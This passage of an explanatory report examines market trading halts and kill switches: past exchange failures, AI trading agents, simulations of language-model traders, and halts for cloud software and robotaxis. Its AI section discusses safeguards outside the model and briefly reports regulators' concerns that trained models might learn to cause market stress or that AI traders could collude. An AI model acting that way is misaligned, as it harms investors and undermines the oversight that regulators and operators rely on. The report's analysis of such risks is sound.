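CME credited the pause with the recovery. In a response reprinted by Misunderstood Finance (2010), it said the pause had let traders provide "much needed liquidity". The timing fits, but prices might have recovered anyway, and CME was praising its own mechanism. A committee that advised the two federal market regulators also thought the pause had worked well. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, the committee warned that five seconds might be too short if major news broke. People would then have to work out what the news meant.

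### When firms stopped themselves

Many trading firms' own systems also stopped that afternoon. According to the official report, quoted by Benzinga, many firms "employ their own versions of a trading pause", triggered by different combinations of market signals. Staff then had to decide whether to resume trading. This is the best evidence from that day of people using a pause to think.

Their decisions made trading harder for everyone else. According to FOW, some firms widened the gap between their bids and offers, some withdrew, and some traded by hand in only a few securities. By 2:45:28 the waiting orders to buy SPY had fallen to about 600,000 shares, a quarter of the morning's level. Just as the futures were about to recover, liquidity also began to disappear in individual stocks.

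An exchange's pause stops buyers and sellers together, but when one firm pauses on its own, only its orders are removed and others can keep selling. Suppose ten market makers each offer to buy 1,000 shares. Someone selling 5,000 shares would use up half of their bids. If seven of the firms pause, bids for only 3,000 shares remain, and the seller is left with 2,000 unsold shares.

Staff who kept their firms out of the market probably made the falls in individual stocks worse for a few minutes. Each decision was still reasonable, because they did not know whether the prices were real or which trades the exchanges would later cancel.

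### A conference call and a halt by hand

In March 2020, exchange staff used the time before each market-wide halt to prepare for it. When a halt looked likely, NYSE opened a conference call and emailed staff at the other stock exchanges, the futures exchanges, the regulators and the clearing companies. According to the MWCB Working Group, the call began before the index reached the 7% trigger on all four days and continued until every stock had reopened.

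CME depended on this call because it does not receive the SIP's halt messages. Its staff waited for NYSE to announce the halt and then stopped futures trading by hand, about one minute after each trigger. Around 4,400 contracts traded in the meantime. The staff had been warned, were already on the phone and had nothing to diagnose, so a minute is close to the best we can expect when people in two organisations have to coordinate.

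The options exchanges had to stop trading in about 900,000 contracts. About 5,000 options trades reached the shared options data feed after the halts had begun, and the exchanges cancelled them, but CME let its late trades stand. A trader who bought an option in that minute and hedged it with a future could therefore have been left holding only the future.

NYSE said at the time that the halts let investors "analyze the situation", but its evidence is about auctions. Its designated market makers took part in 25% more auctions than usual on 9 and 12 March. On 13 March, when there was no halt, they received permission to accept orders after 4:00 p.m. in five stocks whose closing auctions were badly out of balance. As in the slow openings of August 2015, people used the extra minutes to find someone to take the other side of a trade, which can correct a price but does not repair a faulty system.

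### The data feed that failed in 2013

On 22 August 2013 Nasdaq stopped trading in all its listed stocks because the SIP it ran for them had failed. WatersTechnology's *Nasdaq Apologizes for Trading Disruption, Cites NYSE as Catalyst* traces the failure to more than 20 attempts by another exchange, NYSE Arca, to connect and disconnect. The SIP received 26,000 messages per port but had capacity for 10,000. According to Nasdaq's findings, reported by ThinkAdvisor (2013), the overload then exposed "a latent flaw" in the software, and the flaw kept the backup from taking over.

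Signs of trouble had appeared two hours earlier. NYSE Arca began warning traders about problems with some Nasdaq stocks shortly after 10:00 a.m., according to *Nasdaq Shutdown Brings Half of Stock Market to Standstill*, a press report reposted by Infowarrior. The SIP had interruptions from about 10:57 to 11:03. eWeek's *NASDAQ Trading Halted by Technical Issue* reports that at 11:45 Nasdaq described the SIP as working normally, but at 12:09 it warned of new problems.

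Trading stopped at 12:14 p.m. and resumed at 3:25, according to HandWiki's *August 2013 NASDAQ Flash Freeze* (2022). The options exchange MIAX stopped trading options on the affected stocks at 12:26, twelve minutes after trading in the stocks themselves had stopped, according to its *Technical Alert* (2013).

NASDAQ OMX, the exchange's owner, said it had fixed the SIP within the first 30 minutes. The halt lasted 191 minutes, so preparing to restart took at least 161 minutes, or 84% of the halt. Nasdaq had to test the feed, clear old quotes and agree on a plan with other exchanges, regulators and trading firms. It also gave firms time to post new quotes before trading resumed.

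John Edge of NICE Actimize, which sells compliance software, thought this far too slow. In Advanced Trading's *Are "Kill Switches" the Answer for Exchanges?*, he said that the recovery "should take 3 minutes" and that exchanges needed to be able to return to an earlier version of their software. That would have shortened the repair, but most of the delay came afterwards. Firms might, however, have needed less preparation after a stop of only a few minutes.

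### The auctions that never ran in 2023

On 24 January 2023, NYSE failed to hold opening auctions in 2,824 of its 3,421 listed stocks. The SEC's *In the Matter of New York Stock Exchange LLC* (2026) gives an unusually complete account of what staff knew and when.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Evening before | Staff start the backup trading system for maintenance. They later send the shutdown commands to the primary system by mistake, so the backup keeps running. |
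| About 11:00 p.m. | An automatic check of the backup fails. Staff blame unfinished maintenance and mark the check as resolved. |
| 1:01 a.m. | The SIP begins accepting connections. The backup connects first for 2,824 stocks and sends quotes with a price and size of zero. |
| 1:48 a.m. | Alerts have shown staff that both systems are running. They shut down the backup and restart the primary. |
| 3:33 a.m. | By now staff believe that they have solved the problem. |
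| 9:30 a.m. | The primary system skips the auctions. |
| 9:48 a.m. | NYSE announces "STATUS: NORMAL". |
| 10:09 a.m. | Staff discover that some stocks had no opening auction. |
| 10:53 a.m. | Staff know that the problem extends beyond the paused stocks but not how many it affects. |

The restart at 1:48 a.m. did not remove the empty quotes from a separate NYSE data system, which passed a record of them back to the primary. The primary was programmed to treat any published NYSE quote as proof that a stock's auction had already happened, so at 9:30 it went straight to continuous trading.

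Orders meant only for the auction were then cancelled automatically, and the first trade came from the remaining orders. That trade set the first price band. If its price was far too low, buyers could not bid what the stock was worth and trading paused, as happened with the bad starting prices in August 2015.

Pauses of this kind stopped trading in 84 stocks almost immediately. In 2010 the SEC's chair had said the five-minute pause was meant to attract orders, set a reasonable price and resume trading in an orderly way. By that standard the pauses worked, because NYSE's designated market makers ran successful reopening auctions.

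But the pauses did not help staff find the fault. Staff checked whether quotes had stayed at the edge of the bands long enough to trigger a pause, found that they had, and concluded that the pauses were valid. They did not ask why the bands were in the wrong place. When an SEC official called at 9:50, NYSE said a client's quoting had caused the pauses.

Only 3% of the stocks without an auction were paused, so looking at the paused stocks alone would also have understated the problem. NYSE later cancelled trades in 251 stocks, at least 167 of which had not been paused.

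Stempel (2026), in *NYSE fined US$9 million by SEC over glitch that disrupted stock market*, reports that NYSE took 39 minutes to discover the missed auctions and 83 minutes to recognise the scale of the problem. The second figure understates the delay, because staff were still counting the affected stocks at that point. They had ten and a half hours after the failed check the night before to prevent the problem, and took more than 11 hours to discover it.

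### The wrong price bands of 2024

On 3 June 2024 the fault was in the safeguard itself. The securities information processor for NYSE-listed stocks had problems with its price bands between 9:30 and 10:27 a.m., according to a statement by its operator quoted in The Stack (2024). The operator suspected a new software release and switched to a second data centre still running the old version.

Bradham, Doherty and Reinicke (2024), in *An apparent NYSE malfunction caused Berkshire Hathaway stock to plunge 99%*, report that the first wrongful pauses came shortly before 9:45 and affected about 40 stocks. Around 9:50, about a dozen trades in Berkshire Hathaway's Class A shares, which had been trading near $622,000, went through at $185.10. NYSE first gave notice of a technical issue at 9:52, according to Sharecast's *NYSE technical glitch prompts trading halt on Berkshire Hathaway shares* (2024).

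This is a rare case of the quick return to older software that Edge had called for, and the return still took 35 minutes from that notice. Wrong price bands also do not obviously explain trades at $185. In a post reproduced in Markets Media's *NYSE Equities* (2024), Joe Saluzzi of Themis Trading objected that such trades should first have used up all the higher bids.

Berkshire's Class A shares stayed halted until 11:35:54. *Rulemaking Suggestions in Light of the Events of June 3, 2024* (Galik, 2024), a letter to the SEC from the head of the broker Interactive Brokers, describes what happened next. NYSE did not cancel the bad trades until nearly 4:00 p.m., so the last published price remained about $185 throughout the halt. News of the price spread on social media, and many small investors sent market orders to buy.

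The stock reopened at $648,000, about 4% above its price before the fault. It reached $741,971.39 within 98 seconds, then fell by more than $100,000 in a few seconds and closed at $631,110.

The price bands were too wide to prevent this. A 10% band around the reopening price allowed trades up to $712,800, and the band rose with the average price.

So people did use this halt, but many used it to act on a false price. Galik argues that NYSE should have cancelled the $185 trades before reopening the stock, because many of the buyers would then have withdrawn their orders. His argument is convincing, even though his firm had a large financial interest in the matter. Interactive Brokers' *IBKR Trading Notice* (2024) reports that the firm lost about $48 million after taking over many of its clients' trades. The clients were also partly to blame, because anyone who tried to buy a $622,000 share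 for $185 should have suspected an error, and an order with a price limit would have protected them.

### Was restarting slower than repairing?

| | Nasdaq, 2013 | NYSE, 2023 | Price bands, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sign of trouble | Shortly after 10:00 a.m. | About 11:00 p.m. the night before | Shortly before 9:45 a.m. |
| Exchange recognises a problem that day | 12:09 p.m. | 10:09 a.m. | 9:52 a.m. |
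| Repair | Within 30 minutes of the halt | None possible for the missed auctions | 10:27 a.m. |
| Trading restarts | 3:25 p.m. | Paused stocks reopen, apparently before staff find the fault | 11:35 a.m. for Berkshire |
| Trades cancelled | None reported | About 4,341 | About a dozen in Berkshire; others under review |

Restarting clearly took longer in 2013. In 2024 Berkshire reopened 69 minutes after the operator replaced the faulty bands, which had been in use for 57 minutes. Most of the other stocks reopened sooner. NYSE announced at 11:08 that the affected stocks had reopened or were about to. Fox Business' *NYSE technical trading glitch hits Berkshire Hathaway, others* (2024) quotes a later statement that trading had resumed shortly before noon.

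The sequence was reversed in 2023. Trading never stopped in most of the affected stocks, and the pauses in the other 84 ended before anyone had found the cause. An automatic restart is fast because it does not wait for a diagnosis. That helps if the pause has produced a fair price, but it could be dangerous if the fault is still active.

A slow restart can be useful. Nasdaq's long preparation in 2013 led to an orderly reopening. The 2024 halt in Berkshire shares was long enough to correct the published price, but NYSE did not correct it.

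### Cancelling trades

A halt prevents further bad trades, but exchanges can also cancel earlier trades as "clearly erroneous" if their prices were too far from a reference price. This gives people more time to recover, because the damage becomes permanent only when the exchange decides to let those trades stand.

Exchanges used this power to cancel nearly 21,000 trades after the flash crash, according to an Associated Press report in Investment Executive. In January 2023 NYSE cancelled about 4,341 trades, most of them the same day and the rest the next. According to Markets Media's *Resolution of NYSE Opening Auctions Technical Issue* (2023), NYSE cancelled a trade only if the stock had missed its auction, the trade took place after 9:30 but before the first price band arrived, and its price differed from the reference price by more than the LULD percentage.

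Staff applying a test like this need to know which stocks were affected, but not which line of code was wrong. They could cancel the $185 Berkshire trades within hours, although Galik was still calling the technical issue "unspecified" two months later. NYSE cancelled all trades made between 9:50 and 9:51 at or below $603,718.30, which is 3% below $622,390. The decision could not be appealed, according to Pringle (2024).

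Price bands have narrowed this power. When LULD bands do not apply, an exchange can review a regular-hours trade in a stock priced above $50 if the trade was at least 3% from the reference price. When the bands apply, they block trades outside them, and trades inside them are final, with a few exceptions such as new issues. For example, if a stock has a reference price of $100 and a band from $95 to $105, a mistaken sale at $96 is final, although the 3% test would have allowed a review.

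Interactive Brokers asked the exchanges to cancel the trades made during Berkshire's 98-second rise. The exchanges declined at about 6:30 p.m. because the trades had been inside the bands, so Interactive Brokers could not recover its clients' money.

Galik wants exchanges to regain the discretion to cancel such trades in extraordinary circumstances, perhaps only if most exchanges agree. This would help people who trade at absurd prices because of a fault, but it would also make every trade in a disorderly market less certain to stand. The official report on the flash crash found that uncertainty about cancellations can make firms less willing to trade, and market makers gave the same reason for holding back in August 2015.

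His other proposals would avoid this problem by preventing more of the bad trades. For Berkshire's Class A shares, the band would be no wider than 5% or $25,000, whichever was less. After a halt caused by an exchange's own systems, an exchange official would set a fair price from before the fault, and this price would count towards the reference price for the next five to ten minutes. The official would then be using judgment during the halt, when there is time, instead of after the trades.

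Cancelling trades also doesn't undo all the damage. NYSE cancelled thousands of trades after the failed opening and still paid its members more than $5.77 million for trading losses. A wrongful halt can't be cancelled at all. After the 2024 failure, NYSE had to separate the pauses caused by faulty bands from the correct ones, and the finance professor James Angel asked how the exchange could undo a halt.

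### Why short pauses rarely lead to a diagnosis

Nasdaq may have needed as much as 30 minutes to repair its data feed, NYSE took 39 minutes to notice that its auctions had not run, and Knight Capital's staff failed to find the fault in 45 minutes. Citigroup's trader was faster, but only had to recognise a typing mistake in an order they had just entered. Judging by these cases, a firm with a misbehaving algorithm should not expect to find the cause within five minutes, and would be lucky to find it within 15.

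The record is incomplete because, as with kill switches, successes are less likely to become public than failures. But investigators reconstructed some failures minute by minute, and their accounts don't describe anyone successfully diagnosing a problem during a short pause.

Longer stops would help only up to a point. In both 2013 and 2023, staff saw early signs of trouble but wrongly concluded that everything was working again. NYSE had far more time overnight than any trading pause provides, and about as much as the longest discretionary halts in the new overnight session.

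In response to the failure, NYSE now monitors whether each opening auction has taken place, checks separately that the backup system is off, and requires a second person to approve any decision to mark a failed check as resolved. The primary system also keeps its own record of completed auctions.

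## Do these safeguards still work when AI does the trading?

Knight's router and NYSE's trading system followed instructions that people had written, so staff could eventually find the mistake. An AI system that learned its behaviour from data may contain no faulty line of code to find. Few firms appear to let such systems trade on their own yet, so most evidence on how well halts would work on them comes from simulations.

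### How much trading does AI control?

Older trading algorithms follow fixed rules, such as selling when a price drops 1% below its ten-minute average. A machine-learning model learns patterns from past data, for example to predict a stock's price a minute ahead. Firms often feed that prediction into a rule-based program, which places the orders. Firms hand over more of the decision when they use a language-model agent, in which a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, reads prices and news and chooses what to buy or sell.

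Machine learning is well established in trading. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) described firms that used decision trees and similar methods to improve their price predictions. Firms mostly built more complex models, such as neural networks, into rule-based systems with a person involved. They were also experimenting with autonomous strategies, but these need large amounts of good data and can behave unexpectedly in conditions unlike those they were trained on. Market-wide halts are an extreme case of this problem, since they appear on only five days in American trading records.

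A year later, little of this had changed. Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank, said in the speech *Agents of change* that trading firms were using autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research, but warned that this could change quickly.

A survey by the Bank and the FCA in October 2026 asked financial firms how much freedom they give AI agents. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), 80% used agents to support decisions that people still controlled, 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions, 22% reported "conditional autonomy", and only 2% reported broad autonomy. The survey covers the whole financial industry, so it does not show the share of trading that AI controls.

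Small investors may be adopting AI trading agents faster. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) cites more than 150,000 accounts for AI agents at the broker Robinhood by September 2026, though this figure does not measure how much those accounts trade.

### How could AI shorten recovery time?

The Bank of England worries most that many firms will use the same models or data and therefore sell at the same time. The damage would then build up faster than if one firm's program failed, and no single firm's kill switch could stop it. Each system might be working as intended, as portfolio insurance was in 1987.

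Language models from different companies can react alike to news but differently to price changes. Wang and Saxena gave three such models a holding of 300 shares and an unsourced headline saying that regulators were investigating the company's accounts. DeepSeek's and Google's models sold every time, and OpenAI's sold in 77% of cases, nearly always the whole holding. Without the headline, OpenAI's model did not trade on price changes at all, while DeepSeek's sold in 89% of cases after a 6% fall if the holding was already losing money. Google's often bought after a fall if it had only just acquired the shares.

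Language models also react to news faster than most investors. An investor who would have read the news that evening might now use a model to sell within minutes. But language models are slow by the standards of automated trading. TradingAgents, a widely used academic design in which several models analyse a stock before one of them trades, takes more than four minutes to reach a decision, while a high-frequency trading program can act in less than a thousandth of a second.

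A system trained to make money could also learn to sell before a halt, which would strengthen any magnet effect. The Bank of England raises the related risk that models might learn that market stress is profitable and act to cause it, though it doesn't claim to have seen this happen.

Opaque models increase the time people need to correct a failure. If nobody can tell why a neural network is selling, diagnosis could take days, and a five-minute pause or 15-minute halt would make little difference. About half the firms in the Bank's 2024 survey said they only partly understood the AI technology they used.

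This strengthens the case for a kill switch, which staff can use without diagnosing the fault. But they still have to decide whether to use it, and that also becomes harder, because a model that suddenly sells everything may have malfunctioned or may be responding to something its owners have missed. A loss limit set in advance removes the need for that judgment but causes some false alarms.

### What have regulators concluded?

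The International Monetary Fund (IMF) linked AI with circuit breakers in October 2024. *Advances in Artificial Intelligence*, the IMF's chapter on the subject (Abbas, Conde Vitureira and colleagues, 2024), recommended measures to keep over-the-counter markets resilient as AI spreads. In these markets, which include most bond trading, dealers trade directly with customers and each other, so an exchange's halts don't apply. The IMF's blog post on the chapter, *Artificial Intelligence Can Make Markets More Efficient—and More Volatile* (2025), lists circuit breakers, margin requirements (the collateral traders must post) and the resilience of clearinghouses as matters for the authorities. It also recommends that financial institutions map the data, models and infrastructure they depend on. Regulators could use such maps to identify in advance which firms are likely to sell together.

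The Bank of England's 2025 paper focused on monitoring and did not discuss halts. It suggested that the Bank might have to adjust its work on borrowing by non-bank firms if AI made trading more correlated. In October 2025, Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, told MPs that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at that time, according to Commons, in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*.

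The Bank's tone has since changed. In June 2026, Breeden asked whether markets need a new safeguard, similar to a circuit breaker or kill switch, that could restrict or halt all trading if malfunctioning AI caused a crash. She also thought it unrealistic for a person to approve everything an agent does. By November, Hall was warning that AI traders could collude, amplify volatility and threaten liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

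According to Business Quarter, the Financial Policy Committee still judged that month that the use of AI agents in systemically important functions was limited. But it warned that agents could speed up movements of deposits and investments and leave firms and regulators less time to respond. It wants safeguards to grow as firms give agents more authority. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, has drawn up 12 practices for adopting AI, covering areas such as testing and incident management.

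A kill switch that stops only AI trading would need a way to identify which orders came from AI. European trading firms must already know which algorithm is behind each order. Business Quarter describes a harder task for AI agents, where a firm must also establish whom the agent represented and what it was allowed to do.

### Is a halt already a prepared response?

The economists Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann argue that AI could shorten a financial crisis from days to minutes, so authorities need to prepare their responses in advance. If they are right, emergency lending is the response most likely to come too late. In March 2020 the Federal Reserve announced its lending facility eight days after the first market-wide halt. Officials could not design such a facility during a 15-minute halt, but they might have time to activate one whose terms they had already agreed.

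Circuit breakers, by contrast, need no changes to handle AI trading, because they act on prices and orders whether a person, a fixed rule or a neural network is selling.

This is a good reply as far as it goes, but a halt still has to trigger, and that depends on how the price falls. Mizuta and Yagi (2023), in *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges*, tested this in an artificial market with 1,000 rule-based traders and one stock worth 10,000 units of money. For part of each run, every order had a 15% chance of turning into a mistaken sale. A price limit reliably helped only if

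**width of the limit ÷ time window < speed of the fall**

The price fell by about 20.5% when the limits were too loose to matter. It fell only about 3% with a limit of 100 units over 10,000 time steps, and a trading halt with the same settings worked equally well. With a limit of 20 units over 2,000 steps, the halt worked better than the price limit, because unsold shares piled up at the price limit's moving edge and later held back the recovery.

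The halt worked partly because the mistaken sales were due to end at a fixed time whether or not trading continued. Knight's router would have started again after a halt. Mizuta and Yagi limit their finding to erroneous orders in individual stocks.

### A simulated market of language-model traders

Wang and Saxena tested the American trading pause on language-model traders. They recorded how the three models responded to 108 combinations of price, news and holdings, asking about each combination three times. They then filled a simulated market with up to 800 agents that bought and sold with the same probabilities as the models.

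The market has one stock, worth $100. Each agent holds 300 shares and decides once every four minutes, at a different moment from the others. Other investors buy when the price drops below $100, and buy more the further it drops. Each order moves the price more when the market is volatile, as happened in 2010.

Wang and Saxena tested this market with three shocks: a false headline, a sale of 120,000 shares over ten minutes, and a crash like the one in 2010, caused by selling 220,000 shares in five minutes. The table shows the deepest fall, averaged over 50 runs, with agents that behave like DeepSeek's model.

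| | False headline | Large sale | 2010-style crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| 400 agents, no safeguards | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| 400 agents, LULD | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| 400 agents, automatic freeze | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| 400 agents, loss and position limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| 400 agents, second source required for news | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |

After the false headline, the price stayed at $100 for four minutes while the agents decided what to do. It then dropped to about $91 in a typical run and recovered within minutes. The agents' owners lost 5.2% on average, or roughly $620,000 on $12 million of shares, because the agents sold at low prices before the recovery.

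No LULD pause began in any of the 300 headline runs with 200 or 400 agents, because the agents' orders arrived over about four minutes, slowly enough for the band to move down with the price. If a $100 share falls steadily to $92 in four minutes, its five-minute average is $96.80, which puts the lower edge of a 5% band at $91.96. The share has then lost 8% without touching the band.

The real LULD might do slightly better than the simulated one. Wang and Saxena describe a band that follows the average directly, but the real reference price can be 30 seconds old. In the same example, that delay would put the band's lower edge at about $92.67 and start a limit state. But trading would pause only if shares were still on offer at that price after 15 seconds, and the simulated investors buy eagerly at such prices. In another respect, the simulation makes LULD look more effective than it is. Wang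 and Saxena compare their market's depth to that of a thinly traded stock, and most such stocks have a 10% band, which is wider than the simulated one.

In the 2010-style crash, LULD pauses removed more than half of the extra fall caused by the agents. The agents deepened the fall by 8.1 percentage points without pauses and by 3.7 with them. Trading paused twice per run on average, so Wang and Saxena's conclusion that existing pauses miss these crashes is too harsh on LULD in this case.

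### Safeguards outside the model

The automatic freeze worked best across the three shocks. It blocks the agents' new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall, without consulting the language model. Its threshold is three times the normal variation in the price over a minute. In this market, random noise moves the price by about one cent a second, so the threshold is at most

**3 × $0.01 × √60 ≈ $0.23**

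The freeze therefore starts after a fall of less than a quarter of a percent, while LULD allows 5%. An exchange could not halt all trading after such a small move. An agent's operator can stop its own agent, because other investors keep trading, but it has to accept false alarms. In an hour with no shock, the freeze started 2.4 times for 400 agents based on Google's model and stopped them for about 24 minutes in total.

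Loss limits also helped if they stopped an agent from trading. When Wang and Saxena instead had agents sell their shares after a 3% loss, as a stop-loss order does, 400 of 450 shocks caused the price to fall by more than half. Each wave of sales pushed more agents past their limits.

Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 published academic designs for trading agents and found none with a way to halt trading without going through the language model. None of the seven designs with released code enforced a loss or position limit outside the model. These are research prototypes, which cannot place real orders until someone connects them to a broker. American brokers must then apply the market access rule, but a sale of 300 shares is small enough to pass most limits on a single order, even when it is one of hundreds that are dangerous together.

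### What can a simulated market show?

A simulation can reveal a gap in a safeguard. It can also repeat the same crash with and without a halt, which no study of real markets can do. But it cannot establish how likely the crash is, because any estimate depends on the simulation's assumptions about the traders.

Timing is the most important assumption here. When every agent decided once every four minutes, 400 agents always crashed the market (a price fall of at least 5%) after the false headline. When each agent had its own interval of one to ten minutes, 400 agents caused a crash in only 13% of runs, although 600 still caused one in 97%. The second version is more realistic because real agents do not share a schedule. Splitting each sale into four orders prevented crashes with 200 agents but not with 400.

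It takes more agents to crash a deeper market. In a market five times as deep, 1,500 agents crashed the price every time. That is about 1% of Robinhood's agent accounts, but all of them would have to hold the same stock and use the same model.

The agents' behaviour is also based on only nine recorded answers for each market situation. When Wang and Saxena resampled those answers, the share of runs in which 300 DeepSeek-based agents turned the large sale into a crash ranged from 40% to 100%. The result for the headline is better supported. In a separate check, OpenAI's model made each decision live for ten minutes after the headline, and the market crashed as often as when agents followed the recorded answers.

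The simulation also simplifies by assuming that the investors who buy below $100 know what the stock is worth and never withdraw. Many market makers withdrew on 24 August 2015, so a real fall could be deeper and could trigger pauses that did not occur in the simulation.

Language models also can't simply stand in for people. *LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) tested them in a classic experiment in which human traders tend to produce bubbles and crashes. The models' strategies varied less than people's, and large bubbles did not reliably appear. A simulation made up only of language models may therefore understate the instability that human traders cause. The models' similarity to one another is also a reason to study them as traders in their own right.

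Central banks have begun to test how AI manages investments. *Project Logos* (2026), run jointly by the Bank for International Settlements, the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank, compares language models with rule-based programs as managers of simulated portfolios. It examines which conditions make their decisions more or less alike. Portfolio managers typically adjust their holdings over days or months, so the results may be more useful for judging slow sell-offs than for setting the length of a five-minute pause.

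## Can halts and kill switches be carried over to AI-run infrastructure?

Trading halts work as well as they do partly because of the nature of stock markets. People might not be able to stop a taxi fleet, a power grid or thousands of online purchasing programs as safely if AI ran them. The American record suggests six conditions that make a halt workable.

### What does a market halt depend on?

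The most basic condition is that a pause does little harm. An investor who cannot sell for 15 minutes may lose money, but companies go on working and nobody is injured. A halt also needs a signal that shows trouble quickly and reliably. Share prices do this well, because they move within seconds and measure what investors fear losing.

A halt needs an authority that can stop every venue at once, or the activity moves elsewhere, as trading did when smaller European venues halted a stock. It also helps if people can reverse some of what has happened, as exchanges do when they cancel trades at absurd prices, and if they have practised the restart. Exchanges reopen stocks after a halt using the same auction procedure that they run every morning. If the purpose is to correct a fault, people must be able to do something useful before activity resumes.

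American stock markets fully meet only one of these conditions. Their halt rules bind every stock exchange, although futures have a different regulator and CME's staff halt futures trading manually. The markets nearly meet the condition on rehearsal. The trigger is less dependable, because it relied on an out-of-date index in August 2015. Most trades inside the price bands are final. The markets do worst on the condition that matters most for recovery time, because there is no known case of anyone repairing a trading algorithm during a short halt.

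| Condition | US stocks | Cloud software | Robotaxis | Electricity grid | Networks of AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping does little harm | Mostly | Usually, if a backup takes over | Not in traffic | No | Depends on the task |
| Quick, reliable trigger | Mostly | Yes for crashes, less so for wrong answers | Partly | Yes for voltage and frequency | No agreed signal |
| Authority over everyone | Yes | Within one company | Within one fleet | Within one operator's area | No |
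| Reversible outcomes | Partly | Often | Not injuries | Not damaged equipment | Depends on the task |
| Rehearsed restart | Nearly | Yes, at careful companies | Little public evidence | Yes | No |
| People can use the time | Rarely | Often | Not if many cars need help at once | Rarely once a failure spreads | Untested |

### Cloud software

Online services come closest to meeting all six conditions, and their engineers have used automatic stops for years. A large service consists of many small programs that send one another requests. If the program that handles payments slows down, the programs waiting for it fill up with unfinished requests and start to fail too. To prevent this, engineers put a software circuit breaker between the programs. If, for example, more than half of the last 100 requests have failed, the breaker blocks new ones for 30 seconds and returns an error or a stored answer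 instead. It then lets a few test requests through and resumes normal traffic only if they succeed.

The test requests are an improvement on stock market pauses, after which a faulty program can immediately return at full speed.

Engineers also limit the damage from faulty updates by installing each one on a small share of servers first. If errors increase there, the system automatically restores the previous version. Suppose an update breaks a service with a million users, and the system takes five minutes to detect the fault and reverse the update. If the company started with 1% of users, 10,000 people lose the service for those five minutes instead of a million. Staff can then look for the bug without a deadline, because the old version is running.

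Restoring an earlier version of the software helps only if that version works and the computers can still receive it. At Knight Capital, the earlier version did not work. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' computers all at once. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but about 8.5 million Windows computers had crashed, and many could not start up properly to receive the correction. Staff had to repair them by hand, which took some companies days.

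AI makes a circuit breaker's trigger less dependable. A circuit breaker can detect a crashed program by counting its errors, but a language model that starts giving worse answers still replies without producing errors to count. Restoring the old version of an AI agent also does not recall the emails it has sent or cancel the orders it has placed.

### Robotaxis

A driverless taxi can cause harm while trying to reach a safe stop. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. Because its software had misread the collision and did not detect her underneath, it then set off again to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Engineers had designed this manoeuvre to get a stopped car out of traffic. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later.

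Cruise's car should have stayed where it was, but many of Waymo's cars should have moved during a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. The power cut affected 130,000 customers at its height and turned off traffic lights at major junctions. *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) describes videos of robotaxis standing in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

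Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, though they sometimes request confirmation that it is safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But so many cars requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and some of the waiting cars added to the congestion.

Such a queue can grow quickly. In a hypothetical fleet, ten people who each need 30 seconds per request can answer 20 requests a minute. If cars send 15 a minute, the answers come promptly. If a power cut doubles the requests to 30 a minute, the queue grows by ten cars a minute, so after 20 minutes 200 cars are waiting and the next one will wait ten minutes for an answer. Human help that is adequate for separate faults can fail when one event affects the whole fleet. Similarly, sensible controls at individual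 trading firms removed too many buyers at once in August 2015.

Waymo eventually told the fleet to pull over and park, and returned the cars to their depots in waves, according to Smart Cities Dive. It could do this because it controlled every car, whereas no trading firm controls a whole market. Waymo also announced a software update to help cars cross junctions "more decisively" where the traffic lights are out. That should shorten the queue, presumably by relying more on the cars' automated decisions.

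Restarting a robotaxi fleet is also harder than reopening trading in a stock. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that some stopped robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have to free particular cars first. An operator that handles each car separately could miss this.

Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous technology at Carnegie Mellon University, said in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators would be "derelict" if they did not demand proof that robotaxis could cope with an earthquake. An earthquake would be a much harder test than the outage, because ambulances would need clear roads and the cars might lose contact with the people who help them.

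A failure in Wuhan gave some idea of what a crude kill switch for a whole fleet would do. On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 Apollo Go robotaxis, run by the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped working. Spooky (2026), in *Over 100 Self-Driving Robotaxis Stop Working Simultaneously*, cites the city's traffic police and reports that some passengers were stuck for up to 90 minutes. Some could not open the doors, and others were afraid to step out into heavy traffic. The cause was still unclear nine days later.

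A stopped car also has to be able to move again. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reported that idling Waymo cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic for hours during the Fourth of July gridlock in San Francisco. Another Waymo car drove over a lit firework that weekend and caught fire, according to *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026). Passengers in a burning car need to get out at once, wherever the car is.

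No single stop button suits all these cases. The car or its operator has to choose between staying still, pulling over and driving on, and a system that has misread its surroundings may choose badly. This choice will come up more often as fleets grow. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes Waymo expanding to 15 American cities while its cars keep encountering situations they aren't prepared for.

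### Electricity control

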